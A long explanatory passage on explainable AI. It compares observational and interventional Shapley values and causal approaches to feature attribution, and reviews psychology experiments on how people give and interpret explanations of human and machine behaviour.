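The observational version gives *x*₂ 40% of the credit even though changing *x*₂ could not alter the output. The arithmetic is correct, because *x*₂ would help us predict the output if we learned it before the other inputs, and the observational version gives credit for that. Shapley's third condition, that a member who adds nothing gets nothing, still holds for *v* because *x*₂ adds something to *v*, but it fails for *f*, which is what someone asking about the model cares about.

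### The dispute over SHAP

SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values, started a debate over which version is right. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the observational version in 2017. Because it is hard to calculate, they approximated it with the interventional version by assuming that the inputs are independent. The two versions give the same values when that assumption holds, but the inputs to real models are seldom independent.

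Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as an error and developed better approximations to the observational values. They tested these on a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 variables. For one customer, the group of variables that raised the predicted risk most under their method was the group that lowered it most under the original method. They trust their result more because their method came closer to the true Shapley values in simulations. But they had defined the true values as the observational ones, so the simulations could not show that the observational values were the right target.

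A few months later, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the supposed approximation was right and that attempts to improve it were making it worse. They distinguish a thing's true features from the numbers someone enters into the program. A surgeon's job and income are connected in the world, so changing one may affect the other, but anyone can enter a surgeon's job with a student's income into the program. The only causal knowledge we need for the interventional values is that the inputs cause the output. By this they mean the system's output, "not a property of the external world", so their claim applies only to explaining the output.

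Aas and colleagues write that it would be "very odd" to give credit to a feature with no influence on the prediction, but by their definition *x*₂ gets 0.4. These statements are compatible only if "influence" includes what we could learn about the prediction from a feature, and the word then has the same ambiguity that Whately found in "because".

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also describes a practical drawback of each version. Interventional values depend on how the model responds to combinations of inputs that never occur. If a third input is always the product of the first two, for example, filling it in separately will nearly always break that rule and produce a case the model has learned nothing about. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model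 that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial combinations, so that its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

Observational values depend on which features we choose to list. Suppose we add a third input to the example that is an exact copy of *x*₂. The model still outputs *x*₁, but the credit for *x*₁ falls from 0.6 to about 0.47, less than half the total, while *x*₂ and its copy get about 0.27 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures, depending on whether the auditors listed a sensitive feature alongside a perfect stand-in for it.

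### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed settling the argument by choosing values according to their purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit questions about the model, while observational values are "true to the data" and suit questions about the process that generated the data. They supported this proposal with two experiments.

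In the first, they trained a logistic regression, in which the log odds of default are a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict whether borrowers on the lending website LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten, in order, with each feature's average across all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking by interventional Shapley values.

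This result was almost inevitable. For a weighted sum, the interventional value of input *i* is β*ᵢ*(*xᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*), where β*ᵢ* is the input's weight and μ*ᵢ* is its average. The sum falls by exactly this amount when someone replaces *xᵢ* with μ*ᵢ*, so the test measured the same quantity that the ranking was based on. The result confirms that interventional values describe what changes the output, but it does not make them advice for refused applicants, who would have to change their circumstances and not just a number in a file.

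In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise, so they knew which genes were the causes. They then trained a Lasso, a weighted-sum model whose training sets many of the weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each point in the ranking, the observational list contained more of the true causes.

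This happens because of how the Lasso selects genes. When several genes rise and fall together, it tends to keep a few and drop the rest, so it may drop the cause and keep a gene that is only correlated with it. The cause then has an interventional value of zero, since the model doesn't use it, but it gets some observational credit through its correlation with the gene that the model kept. The observational values therefore helped by sharing credit among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, a similar model that shares credit in another way, by spreading its weights over correlated genes. Its interventional values identified the causes about as well as the Lasso's observational values did, and fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours of preparation for the observational values.

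The simulated response was also an easy case. It depended only on the 40 genes and the noise, so no gene's activity could be an effect of the response, and no hidden variable could affect both. In real data, an effect of the outcome can be among its best predictors, and it would get observational credit too.

Chen and colleagues found the same spreading of credit in another experiment, where it was less desirable. They trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it received observational credit even though it was not an input to the model. They suggest that this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but concede that a simple check of correlations could also do this.

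#### Two readers of the same model

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, use the model *f* = *x*₁ to argue that different people need different versions of the calculation. In their court example, *x*₁ is whether a convict has reoffended before and *x*₂ is race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. In their hospital example, *x*₁ is a high heart rate, *x*₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. They think the patient should see some credit for obesity, because losing weight might lower the heart rate.

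They also divide each observational value into a part that comes directly from the input and a part that comes through its correlations. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the whole 0.4 for *x*₂ comes through correlation. A doctor who saw that division would at least know that the model does not use obesity.

Michiels and colleagues disagree with the slogan that observational values are "true to the data", because these values also depend on the model. The formula supports their view, since it averages the model's output, *f*(*X*), and does not include the real outcome. If the model is wrong about heart attacks, its observational values will describe how patients' features correlate with its mistakes.

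By 2026 researchers had largely stopped trying to decide which version of Shapley values was best. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the two versions as answers to different questions: how the output would change if we forced a feature to take another value, and how our expectation of the output changes when we observe the feature. They recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version. They also warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for effects in the world, but for effects on the output the one assumption of Janzing and colleagues is enough, since anyone can change an input and run the model again.

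### Association without causation

The hospital example makes observational values look more useful than they are. The patient wants to know whether losing weight would reduce the risk. Suppose that the model is perfect, so that the real risk depends on heart rate exactly as the model's output does. Let *H* be heart rate and *W* weight, both on a standard scale, and let *U*, *U*′ and *Z* be independent standard normal variables. At least three structural causal models would produce a correlation of 0.8:

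| Why the two are correlated | Equations | Observational credit for weight | Change in real risk if weight rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight affects heart rate | *W* = *U*; *H* = 0.8*W* + 0.6*U*′ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Heart rate affects weight | *H* = *U*; *W* = 0.8*H* + 0.6*U*′ | 0.4 | 0 |
| A third factor affects both | *H* = 0.89*Z* + 0.45*U*; *W* = 0.89*Z* + 0.45*U*′ | 0.4 | 0 |

The data and the observational values would be the same in all three cases, but losing weight would help only in the first. A doctor may have good reasons to believe the first, but those reasons come from medical research, not from the Shapley values. "True to the data" therefore means true to the associations in the data. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use observational values because knowledge of the causes is often unavailable.

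### Inputs that cancel noise

A model's output can also depend on an input that has no association with the target. For example, one microphone might record a speaker and an engine together, while a second, beside the engine, records only the engine. If *a* is the speech and *d* is the engine noise, the recordings are *x*₁ = *a* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*. A model that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the speech exactly.

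Suppose that at some moment *a* = 1 and *d* = 2, so *x*₁ = 3, *x*₂ = 2 and the output is 1. If speech and noise both average zero, the formula for weighted sums gives interventional values of 3 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂. These values describe the model correctly, because with *x*₂ at its average of 0 the output would have been 3. As a claim about the world, the −2 would mean that the engine noise reduced the speech by 2, which is false because the speaker would have said the same thing with the engine off.

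Statisticians call *x*₂ a *suppressor variable*, meaning that it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input, not by carrying information about the target. Switching to observational values does not solve the problem, because the credit for the engine moves closer to zero but is still negative. If *a* and *d* are independent and standard normal, *v* is 1.5 for *x*₁ alone, 0 for *x*₂ alone and 1 for both, so the observational values are 1.25 for *x*₁ and −0.25 for *x*₂.

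Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified equation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15%, whatever the patient ate. By their equation, if the glucose reading is 135, the probability of diabetes is about 66% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, but only about 3% if the patient ate 85. The larger breakfast explains more of the high reading, which makes diabetes less likely.

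Observational Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative contribution to the probability of diabetes. Someone could conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease, when it only affects how the doctor should interpret the test. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes glucose a *collider*. Looking only at cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes. Martin and Haufe argue that no method can reliably remove such associations using only the data and the model, because a food that really does prevent disease could have the same negative value. We can tell the two cases apart only because we know the causal relationships between breakfast, glucose and diabetes.

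Their remedy, cc-Shapley, requires the user to supply a diagram of the causes. It then intervenes on the other features instead of holding them at their observed values, so each difference in the Shapley formula becomes:

E[*Y* | *Xⱼ*, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)]

Here *Y* is the real target, such as having diabetes, and *Xⱼ* is the feature whose importance we want to know. Carbohydrates now get zero credit. Glucose still gets credit, even though in the example it is an effect of diabetes and not a cause, because the method observes *Xⱼ* rather than intervening on it, and a high glucose reading is still good evidence of diabetes. So cc-Shapley removes one kind of misleading association, but the features that still get credit aren't necessarily causes of *Y*.

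### Gaps in an attribution

Even as explanations of a model, Shapley values are incomplete. They depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, so two programs that always give the same outputs have the same Shapley values, even if they compute those outputs differently. One program might compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ directly, while another computes 2*x*₁ and then subtracts the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. The values for both are 3 and −2, although an internal explanation of the second program would have to include its extra steps.

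With text, it is also unclear how the model represented a highlighted input. Jacovi and colleagues consider a program that classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive. If an attribution method highlights "Mexican", it identifies the word that caused a representation but not the representation itself. The program might be treating the word as a nationality or as a type of food.

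We could change the review to "Best Indian I've ever had!" to test whether the nationality matters, and to "Best fish I've ever had!" to test whether any food would do. The program may respond differently to these, and we can't tell from the highlighted word which response to expect. An attribution also leaves out the foil, so a reader can't tell whether the word mattered compared with another nationality, another food or no word at all. Jacovi and colleagues expect readers to fill such gaps with guesses, which experiments can test.

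The attribution also doesn't explain why the meal was good. The word "Mexican" may have raised the program's estimate of the reviewer's opinion, but the reviewer presumably liked the meal because of something about the cooking.

### One causal model or two?

Karimi argues that explainable AI is really causal inference under another name. He sorts its questions into six:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
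- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make this decision for this input?
- Why would the decision have been different if the input had been different?

He says all six are queries to a structural causal model. The first two need only the distribution of the data and the factors that generate it, the middle two need interventions, and the last two need counterfactuals about a particular case. If he is right, the same mathematics covers questions about patients and questions about programs, which might suggest that we no longer need to distinguish the two kinds of question.

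He supports the argument with two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is *sufficient* to answer all six questions accurately and completely, assuming that no variable indirectly causes itself, there are no unmeasured common causes, and the model's outside influences are well defined. The second is that the true model is *necessary*, since any other model will get at least one of the six questions wrong. This theorem assumes that the questions are a "separating family", meaning that any two different causal models differ in their answer to at least one question.

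The theorems establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so, unsurprisingly, the true model provides such answers. The second theorem also follows almost immediately from its assumption. He replies that the theorems describe an ideal that researchers try to approximate but rarely reach, like the best possible classifier in statistics. That is a reasonable use for them, but the second theorem doesn't show that each question requires the whole causal model. We could explain why *f* = *x*₁ gave the output 1 without knowing why its inputs were correlated.

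The proof of the second theorem also shows how easily the two kinds of explanation can be confused. When discussing how a model turns inputs into outputs, Karimi warns that a hidden variable might affect both the inputs *X* and the output *Y*, or that *Y* might cause *X*. Here *Y* has changed from the system's output to a fact in the world. The worries are serious if *Y* is a disease and *X* its symptoms, but not if *Y* is a program's output, because we can set the inputs ourselves and run the program, and an output cannot cause the inputs that produced it.

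We can put everything about the two microphones into a single causal model and still keep them apart. Let *a* and *d* be speech and engine noise, let the recordings be *x*₁ = *a* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, and let the output be *ŷ* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Starting from *a* = 1 and *d* = 2, three interventions have these results:

| Intervention | Speech (*a*) | Output (*ŷ*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set the number *x*₂ to 0 inside the computer | 1 | 3 |
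| Turn off the engine (*d* = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Silence the speaker (*a* = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Changing the engine recording alters the output but not the speech, while turning off the engine alters neither, because both recordings change together. The table contains one causal model but two things to explain, the output and the speech, each with its own column. Karimi in effect keeps this distinction too, since he assigns some questions to "the world's SCM" (structural causal model) and others to "the model's SCM". His framework restates the distinction in a common language and has the advantage of also showing how the two are connected. In this example, the output is right because the speech is one of its causes.

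We learn about the two causal models in very different ways. The developers of a neural network can intervene on any part of it, although, as Karimi says, its billions of small steps mean nothing to a person until someone groups them into larger concepts. Researchers have to infer the equations for heart disease from data, and several causal models may fit the same data equally well, as the three accounts of weight and heart rate did. Karimi accepts that in practice people will have to make do with partial causal models, and that correlations may be good enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

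### Estimating effects in the world

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, set aside the question about the model and try to answer the one about the world. For each feature in a table of data they want to know its *feature intervention effect*:

Δ*ᵢ* = E[*Y* | do(*Xᵢ* = +1)] − E[*Y* | do(*Xᵢ* = −1)]

Here *Y* is the recorded outcome, not a model's prediction of it, and the features are on a standard scale, so the formula compares a high value with a low one. The difference is then divided by the standard deviation of *Y*. In this formula, "do" refers to an intervention on the patients, customers or whatever else the table describes. Interventional Shapley values also use "do", but there the intervention is on a program's inputs, and the program's output is averaged.

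To estimate these effects, Flaxman and colleagues wrote programs that generate artificial worlds from structural causal models. Since they knew the equations, they could calculate the true effect of every feature. They trained a neural network, called FADO, to estimate the effects from a table of data from such a world. FADO estimates all the effects in a new table at once, without a predictive model to explain.

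Small test cases show where SHAP and FADO differ. If a feature is an effect of the outcome, SHAP assigns it high importance because it helps predict the outcome, while FADO estimates an effect close to zero. If a feature affects the outcome only through another column in the table, SHAP assigns it little importance because the predictor relies on the other column, but FADO detects its effect.

Flaxman and colleagues compared various methods' estimates with the true effects in 500 new artificial worlds of each type. In one type, with linear equations, five features and non-normal noise, the correlation was 0.98 for FADO and 0.51 for SHAP. With hidden common causes, it was 0.83 and 0.48. SHAP's scores measure how far someone would go wrong by using predictive credit to decide what to change. They don't measure SHAP's quality, because it isn't designed to estimate effects. The comparison also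 favours FADO because the test worlds resembled those it was trained on.

Results on real data are more mixed. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, which was built for that task. In a marketing experiment, a company e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data as an extra column. Changing that column could not make anyone visit the website, so its true effect is zero, but FADO estimated a large effect of 1.03. It estimated −0.01 for the e-mail, which was less than the effect in the experiment. SHAP also ranked the copied column first, but that ranking was accurate as an account of the predictor, which had learned to rely on the column.

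Any method that is given only a table cannot avoid some mistakes. The three accounts of weight and heart rate would produce identical tables, so FADO would have to give the same answer for all of them, although the true effects differ. Flaxman and colleagues show that with enough data, ideal training would lead to an average of the possible answers, weighted by how common each kind of world was in training. Even a correct feature intervention effect is an average over a population. It could show that treating syphilis generally prevents paresis, but explaining why Smith has paresis would require a counterfactual about him.

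The model recovers the speech perfectly from the two microphone recordings, and the Shapley values for the recordings were 3 and −2. The correct feature intervention effects are both zero, because changing either recording would not change what the speaker said.

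## Experiments on how people give and read explanations

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead its reader. Readers interpret it partly through habits they learned by explaining one another's behaviour. Psychologists were studying these habits long before explainable AI existed.

### Reasons and what lies behind them

For decades, social psychologists sorted explanations of behaviour by whether they cited the person or the situation. In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett used this division to predict that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by lasting traits. For example, a man who shouts at a waiter blames the slow service, while the people at the next table decide he is bad-tempered. The prediction later entered the textbooks.

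The psychologist Bertram Malle thinks this division misses a more important one. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) gives the example of Anne, who wants to do well in a test. Her wish explains both why she studied all night and why she was nervous about the results. Both explanations cite the same fact about the same person, so the older division puts them together. But doing well was Anne's reason for deciding to study, whereas she did not decide to be nervous.

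Malle therefore first asks whether people regard a behaviour as intentional. If they don't, they explain it by plain causes, as they would any physical event. If they do, they can choose between reasons, the causal history of those reasons, and enabling factors. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf list all four as tools people use to explain behaviour. The last column below applies them to the imaginary car that misread a speed limit.

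| Mode | What it cites | A person | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | A belief or desire on which the agent acted | Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window | It drove at 50 because it took the limit to be 50 |
| Causal history of reasons | Something that lay behind the agent's reasons | Jessie punished her son because she is a tyrant | It drove at 50 because debris covered its camera |
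| Enabling factor | Something that made an intended action succeed | Jessie caught her son because she can run fast | It reached 50 because its motor was powerful enough |
| Plain cause | Something that brought about an unintended event | Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well | It left the road because it hit a bump |

The two explanations of the punishment come from Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002). They point out that Jessie might have thought "My son broke the window, so I should punish him", but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant, so I should punish my son". A reason has to be something the agent was aware of. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room if she didn't know he had. A reason also has to make the action look sensible from the agent's point of view. Miller describes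 research in which people judged that behaviour did not make sense if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions were inconsistent.

However, a reason can be false. Even if the dog broke the window, Jessie punished her son because she thought he had done it. A reason is like the car's mistaken representation of the limit in this respect.

The older division between person and situation cannot separate reasons from causal histories, because either can mention the person or the situation. If someone works 14 hours a day, "a project is due" is a reason and "long hours are the custom there" is a causal history, but both would count as "situation" under the older division.

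Tests have also provided little support for the older prediction. In an analysis of 173 studies, Malle found an average effect of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method, and a correction for unpublished results brought it to zero. The average was higher, at 0.32, in 20 studies that analysed people's own words instead of their ratings. Malle and colleagues then ran six new studies using people's own words and found no evidence for the older prediction, but they did find the differences that Malle's scheme predicts. For example, people give more reasons for their own actions than for other people's. Knobe and Malle think this is because people usually know their own reasons, or believe they do, while an onlooker often has to give another kind of explanation.

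They think the wording of people's answers explains some of the earlier results. If someone asks why a woman went to a certain café, we can answer "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" or "because they have the best cappuccino". Both answers give the same reason, but the second sounds like a fact about the café, so a researcher might record it as a reference to the situation.

Explanations of AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way. "The car drove at 50 because the limit was 50" is correct as a report of what the software represented but false as a statement about the road. Writing "because the software took the limit to be 50" would make the first meaning clear.

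### Giving machines reasons

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compared how people explained the behaviour of humans and robots. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including reasons, but used some of them at different rates. Thellman and de Graaf conclude from this and similar research that robots should explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people are comfortable with that language.

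The similarity has limits. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected of robots cited perception, desire or thinking, and very few cited a feeling or a choice. Only two explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This could be because people usually leave the contrast in a why-question unstated, or because they had no contrast in mind.

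People can say that a robot "wanted" to open a door without believing it has a mind. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that believing this makes no difference to how people predict behaviour. On this view, two people who ascribe the same wants and beliefs to a robot will expect it to do the same things, even if only one of them thinks the wants are real.

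People may ascribe the wrong mental states to a machine and so predict the wrong behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper was looking away. In 19% of cases, participants explained Pepper's next action by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about objects and have no working understanding of other minds, so these explanations probably cited a belief Pepper did not have. Participants who gave these explanations were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. We can't tell whether ascribing this belief made them less willing, since people who readily ascribe suspicion to a robot may differ from others in many ways.

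#### What people like in an explanation of a car

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested which kinds of explanation people prefer for a vehicle. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows down for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of the animations, knowing where the blue car was heading, and responded to four prompts for each:

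- *Descriptive*: describe what the car did.
- *Purposive* (or teleological): explain why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal.
- *Mechanistic*: explain how the situation influenced it to take these actions.
- *Counterfactual*: describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these responses, leaving out the descriptions. Five to seven people rated each response. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was into a single measure of quality.

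Responses to the mechanistic and purposive prompts scored higher than responses to the counterfactual prompt. The differences were small but statistically reliable (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09), and neither of the two clearly outscored the other. The best predictor of quality was how much a response seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt the writer had answered. People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let".

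The low ratings for counterfactuals contrast with earlier research. Gyevnar and colleagues mention an experiment by Celar and Byrne on a program that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People found counterfactual explanations of its decisions more satisfying than mechanistic ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a self-driving car as an agent with goals, whereas a program that applies a simple rule does not invite this. That may be right, but there are two other possible reasons for the difference:

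- The counterfactual prompt didn't ask for an explanation. It asked for a different situation, such as one with no pedestrians. A counterfactual can also express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", but the prompt did not invite answers like that.
- The writers knew the car's destination and the raters did not. A response that mentioned the goal therefore told the raters something new.

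Half the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the quality of their responses or to how purposive the responses seemed, which suggests that writers explained the two kinds of car in the same way. The raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the result doesn't show that readers find purposes equally convincing for humans and machines.

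The ratings could not measure accuracy either. The researchers had designed the animations themselves, so there was no driving software that a response could describe correctly or incorrectly. If real software stopped at a crossing because of a rule about road markings, "to let the pedestrians cross" would still sound like a good explanation, but an internal explanation would have to mention the rule.

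### When people misstate their own reasons

Nisbett, who had helped to make the earlier prediction about persons and situations, came to doubt that people explain their own choices better than they explain other people's. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), he and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgments and, when asked to explain one, work out a plausible explanation from general ideas about what causes what.

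In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discussed, students read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied details of the file, such as whether she was attractive or had once spilled coffee at an interview, to calculate how much each detail affected the judgments. Except when judging her intelligence, the students were poor at saying which details had influenced them. Their answers closely matched those of people who had not read the file and were only guessing how such details would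 influence someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same general knowledge, which would mean that the students explained their own judgments with beliefs about how people usually think.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised the main criticism in a 1978 reply, which was that the participants lacked information the researchers had. Researchers discover the influence of something like position by comparing many people's choices. Each shopper made a single choice and had nothing to compare it with, so their failure to detect the influence doesn't show that they had no access to their own thoughts. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any correct answer to a lucky match between someone's general ideas and the truth.

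The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raised another objection in 2014, about what the shoppers' answers meant. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and switched to a later pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the best so far, they would tend to choose the last of the identical pairs. A shopper who said "I chose it for its quality" would then be correctly reporting her comparison, and position would have affected her only through the order in which she compared the pairs.

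In Malle's terms, she gave her reason and left out its causal history. This is a good defence of shoppers who did not mention position, since the researchers had asked for reasons. It is a weaker defence of those who denied that position had any effect, because on this account many of the choices would have changed if the same stockings had been in a different order. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but not that they usually invent the reasons they give. A similar question arises about language models' accounts of themselves, although researchers can rerun a model with a changed input, which they cannot do with a shopper.

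### Conclusions about the world

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the input would have changed the output. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether reading such explanations leads people to believe something about the world that the explanations don't support. They ran two experiments with 364 participants in total.

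Participants imagined that a friend called Tom had asked them how he could earn more. In the first experiment, Tešić and Hahn divided 93 people at random into three groups:

- The *control group* (30 people) read nothing about AI.
- The *prediction group* (31 people) read that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000 a year, which was close to the median UK salary.
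- The *explanation group* (32 people) read the same prediction, together with a counterfactual explanation for each fact.

Tešić and Hahn chose facts with different likely connections to salary. An advanced degree may help someone earn more. Expensive clothes and a penthouse flat are more likely to be effects of a high salary. An office plant seems unrelated to salary, but the explanation group read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

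Everyone then answered the same questions about each fact, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the plant, one question was whether they would expect employees who own an office plant to have higher salaries, which tested whether they saw the plant as good evidence of a high salary. Another was whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of increasing his salary, which in effect tested whether they saw it as a cause. Something can be good evidence without being a cause, as with the barometer and the storm.

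The results below cover all nine facts together. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Expecting a higher salary | Recommending it to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction group against control group | Higher (*p* = 0.03) | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.74) |
| Explanation group against prediction group | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.36) | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |

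Learning which facts the system used made people think those facts were better evidence of salary. Reading the counterfactual explanations did not raise that belief any further, but it made people more willing to recommend the facts as ways to earn more. It had no detectable effect on recommendations about the degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended strongly.

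The explanation about the plant could be entirely correct. Giving Tom a plant would change the system's input and its prediction, but if salaries do not depend on plants, his pay would stay the same. This is easy to miss because similarly worded explanations are often useful. Tešić and Hahn give the example of an applicant who would have got a loan if his salary had been at least £30,000. In that case the system's output is the decision he cares about, so he has good reason to want to change it. A higher prediction would not help Tom, who wants a higher salary.

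The effect was small, with the difference between groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers. The explanation group also learned more than the prediction group. They read that each fact alone could change the prediction, while the prediction group read that they did not know how much each fact mattered. No group received another type of explanation, such as a list of the most important facts, so we can't tell whether the counterfactual wording caused the effect or whether any explanation would have. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest rise in how much people valued the facts as evidence.

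#### A warning

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and larger groups. The explanations again made people more willing to recommend the facts, but again did not detectably raise the facts' value as evidence any further (*p* = 0.31). This time, people given only the prediction were also more willing than the control group to recommend the facts.

Tešić and Hahn also gave half of the participants a warning. Warned participants in the explanation group read that AI systems learn correlations, that a fact correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one, and that the system's explanations were also about these correlations. The warning appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

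In the explanation group, people who saw the warning gave weaker recommendations than people who did not (*p* = 0.01). Their recommendations were no longer detectably different from those of people who had seen only the prediction. But they still recommended the facts more than the control group did, with or without a warning. The warning therefore removed most or all of the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of consulting an AI system. It made no detectable difference to the recommendations of people who had seen only the prediction.

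Both experiments used members of the public from the UK and Ireland, mostly women, who spent about eight minutes on the task. Tešić and Hahn made up the AI system, the nine facts and their explanations. Nobody had to act on the advice, and participants risked nothing by recommending a plant to an imaginary friend. People might be more careful if they had to pay penthouse rent themselves. On the other hand, most people know something about salaries and can see that the plant is a strange suggestion. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on subjects that people know less about, which would include much of medicine, but they did not test this.

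### Conclusions about the model

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied people who drew the wrong conclusions about the model itself. They trained a neural network on real credit data and presented its output as a score for people who wanted a higher credit card limit. They then interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, who had a score of 31. Each person saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

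- A *feature importance* chart of Shapley values, giving each feature's contribution to Alex's score.
- A counterfactual explanation with the smallest changes that would produce a better score.
- A set of *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, each of which plots how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, Xuan and colleagues asked which features had affected the score most, whether a certain feature had raised or lowered it, whether increasing that feature would raise or lower it, and what Alex could change to get a score of 50. None of the explanations contains the answers to all four questions.

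The participants usually read correctly what an explanation contained. When the answer was missing, they seldom noticed, and they filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked. Four assumed they could tell which way to change a feature from the fact that it had lowered Alex's score. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its ICE curve, and one said the on-time payment rate mattered most because it had the steepest curve.

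A simple model shows why these assumptions fail. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of inputs, and each input's contribution is again its weight times its distance from the average.

| Feature | Weight | Distance from average | Contribution to the score | Effect of raising the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time payments | 2 | −3 | −6 | +2 |
| Recent loan applications | −2 | 3 | −6 | −2 |
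| Savings | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

On-time payments and loan applications make the same negative contribution, but the applicant should make more on-time payments and fewer loan applications. Savings have the steepest curve, although they contributed nothing to the current score. They would also appear in the counterfactual explanation, because a change of 1 in savings is the smallest change that would raise the score by 5.

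Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because someone who wants to know more than an explanation covers needs to understand technical details it leaves out. This is a more specific version of Jacovi and colleagues' suggestion that readers would fill the gaps in attributions with guesses.

#### Repairing the mistakes

Seeing more explanations did not reliably help. When the nine participants saw all three on one screen, they had the information they needed but tended to rely on a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm it. Xuan and colleagues then let them question a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. The participants got the right information but often kept their mistaken ideas about the explanation they had started with. One person still treated the features in the counterfactual explanation as the important ones, even after reading about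 feature importance.

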